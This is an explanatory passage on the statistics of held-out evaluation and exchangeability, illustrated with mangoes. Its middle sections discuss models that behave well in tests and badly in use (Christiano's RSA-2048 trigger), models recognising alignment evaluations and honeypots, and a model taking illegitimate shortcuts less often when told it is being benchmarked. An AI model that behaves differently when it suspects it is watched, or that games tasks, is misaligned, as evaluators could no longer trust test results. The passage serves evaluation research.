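So far, the future mangoes have come from the same market as the held-out ones. Suppose a model makes 9 mistakes on 180 held-out mangoes of a common variety and 7 on 20 of a rare one. Its estimated error is $\frac{16}{200}=0.08$. At a new stall where half the mangoes are of the rare variety, the error should be about $0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.35=0.20$.

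This reweighting corrects the estimate if the model's error rate within each variety is the same at both stalls. It also raises the estimate's standard deviation from 0.019 to about 0.054, because half of the estimate now comes from 20 mangoes. If the rare variety is also riper at the new stall, reweighting by variety is not enough, and the shopper needs to taste some mangoes there.

Her training mangoes do not have to come from the new stall, because the shorter proof for independent data requires only that the test cases and the future cases come from the same distribution.

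Paul Christiano proposed that a model learn a set of written forecasting assumptions from past data, which people would then use to answer new questions. A second model would learn to imitate their answers, so it would train on the same kind of question it would face in use, with human answers as the ground truth. AI alignment researchers have disagreed about how much this helps with a model that might behave well in tests and badly in use.

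One side in the debate doubted that this made the data i.i.d., because developers train on some cases and deploy on others, and a model might detect the difference. Christiano gave the example of a model that behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Tests before then would not reveal the later bad behaviour. On this view, the proposal's real advantage is that people can check any of the model's answers. By checking a random sample of answers during use, they can fairly estimate the model's average behaviour in use.

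The other side replied that the checked cases were an ordinary validation set, drawn at random from deployment, and that the usual theorem explained why it worked. It also fails in the usual way if the model can predict which answers people will check. Both sides then agreed that the guarantee requires the checked and unchecked cases to match, while training data from the same source matters because it makes the model perform well. This seems right, and it is the swap argument again, since random selection makes the checked and unchecked cases interchangeable.

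Replacing the ground truth with a justification that convinces a person assumes that people are convinced only by correct answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, and the checker accepts all the correct answers and two fifths of the wrong ones, the error rate measured by random checks will average 3% rather than 5%.

Even perfect checks support only a claim about the average. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and people check 300 at random and find no serious error. If 100 of the answers were seriously wrong, the chance of finding none of them would be just under 5%, so the rate of serious errors is probably below 1%. But if only one of the 10,000 answers is catastrophic, the checks have only a 3% chance of including it.

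### Tests that models recognise

If a test case and a real case were exchangeable, no one could do better than chance at telling which was which. So if a model can reliably recognize test cases, they are not exchangeable with real ones. This conclusion depends on which cases the model can tell apart.

In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or because a task was a *honeypot*, a task with a tempting opportunity to misbehave. This shows that the two kinds of test come from different populations, though nobody had assumed that they came from the same one. The comparison included no real use, so it does not show that either kind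 differs from real use. The fake-looking environments are a reason to suspect that the alignment tests do, but establishing this would require comparing them with real tasks.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came closer to that comparison. It ran tasks from deployment in its own test environment, and models could not reliably distinguish the results from real deployment data. When prompted, however, models could still pick out alignment evaluations. The realistic environment had mostly removed one clue, but the tasks themselves were still recognisable.

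Test cases can differ from real cases without making the estimated risk wrong. Suppose test cases and real cases are mixed in equal numbers, and let $a$ be the accuracy of the best possible method for telling them apart. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the average losses on the two kinds of case differ by at most $2a-1$. If $a=0.55$, the test result is off by at most 0.10. If $a=1$, the bound doesn't rule out any size of error, but the error could still be zero, because a model may recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. A model's failure to recognise tests doesn't show that $a$ is small, because another method might tell the cases apart more accurately.

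Two experiments from November 2026 measured behaviour directly and found errors in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations, so the tests made the models look worse than they were. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured greatly raised its success rate if the description was correct and greatly lowered it if the description was wrong.

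In the other experiment, a similar announcement did change behaviour. The LessWrong author peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a honeypot task stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment, but a developer who used Fable 5.2's runs with the extra line to predict its behaviour without it would have underestimated the shortcut rate by 27 percentage points. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction can make a test score reliable. The remedy is to sample real cases, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do by tracking the gap.

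### Which population does OpenAI's code represent?

Held-out data can be new to a model even when it is unclear what population they represent. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies compare their models by log-perplexity, and published OpenAI's own record. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains.

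Thirteen models, beginning with GPT-3.5, were scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to their losses for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The geometric mean probability that the models give to the correct token grew by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

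If OpenAI chose the files at random and kept them and their copies out of training, the loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on other code from the same codebase and period. Extending the estimate to novels, medical records or another company's code requires a further argument. The loss on OpenAI's code could fall faster because the models became better at predicting all kinds of text, or because their training data came to contain more code like OpenAI's. Scoring the same models on several kinds of text would separate the two explanations.

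Some indirect evidence suggests that the kind of text matters little. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how quickly a general index of capabilities rises among open-weight models with the same log-perplexity. The index rose about half as fast as it does for the best open models, and the rate hardly depended on whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other training data. He is unsure whether this holds for closed models from companies like OpenAI.

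His main result also shows that predicting text and succeeding at tasks are different targets. OpenAI's models are another example. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. It concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Log loss measured before those stages cannot reflect the improvements they add.

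Using one fixed sample helps when comparing models, because an unusually hard sample raises every model's loss, and most of that increase cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. Some of it remains, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and the blog describes this as possible but unlikely.

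OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model gives the whole file the same probability as before. Measuring loss per character would remove this effect. The change came long before February 2026, so it could distort the slow early part of the record, and therefore the ratio of seven, but it can't by itself explain the later fall.

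### Testing for exchangeability

A test can detect some of these failures. Suppose a shopper eats twelve bad mangoes and then twelve good ones. If the sequence were exchangeable, all 2,704,156 orders of twelve good and twelve bad mangoes would be equally likely. Only one order puts all the good ones last, so she can reject exchangeability with great confidence.

A *permutation test* applies this reasoning to any data. It takes a number that measures the suspected pattern, such as the average loss in the second half minus the average loss in the first, and compares its value for the actual order with its values for 999 random reorderings. Under exchangeability, and if there are no ties, the actual value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is among the 50 largest with probability 5%. This requires no assumption about the population.

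The shopper can compare old mangoes with new ones by training a classifier to tell them apart. She sets aside 200 mangoes, tossing a coin to decide whether each comes from the old group or the new one, and tests the classifier on those. If it gets 120 right, the two groups almost certainly differ, because guessing would get at least that many right only about 0.3% of the time.

She can also test continuously by betting. Suppose she records a fixed model's losses one at a time, with no ties. Under exchangeability, each new loss is equally likely to have any rank among the losses so far, whatever the earlier ranks were. She starts with one euro and multiplies her money by 1.5 when a new loss falls in the upper half and by 0.5 when it falls in the lower half. If the new loss has the middle rank, she flips a coin to decide which half it counts in. The game is fair under exchangeability, so her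 money is a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 40 euros is at most $\frac1{40}$. If 16 of 20 new losses fall in the upper half, she has 41 euros and good evidence that the losses are rising.

All these tests examine the order of the data or the difference between two groups of data, and shuffling destroys that evidence. Once shuffled, the file with 400 copied records is exactly exchangeable and passes any permutation test, but its leave-one-out error is still 0.30, while the error on fresh mangoes would be 0.50. Finding the copies requires comparing the records themselves. The tests also cannot distinguish a single run of the Pólya urn from independent draws with the same long-run share of white, but an unbiasedness proof still holds in that case because it needs only exchangeability.

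Rejecting exchangeability does not show whether the risk has changed. A classifier might tell old mangoes from new ones by a redesigned sticker that the shopper's model ignores. The shopper could avoid this problem by testing the losses instead of the features, but she would need labels for the new mangoes, and with enough labels she could estimate the new risk directly.

A test may find nothing because it had too little data or measured the wrong pattern. If 1% of the mangoes at a new stall belong to a variety that the model always misjudges, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, in which case no test on that sample can find the problem. Testing can also fail in Christiano's example, because the model's losses in tests and in use can have exactly the same distribution until somebody factors RSA-2048.
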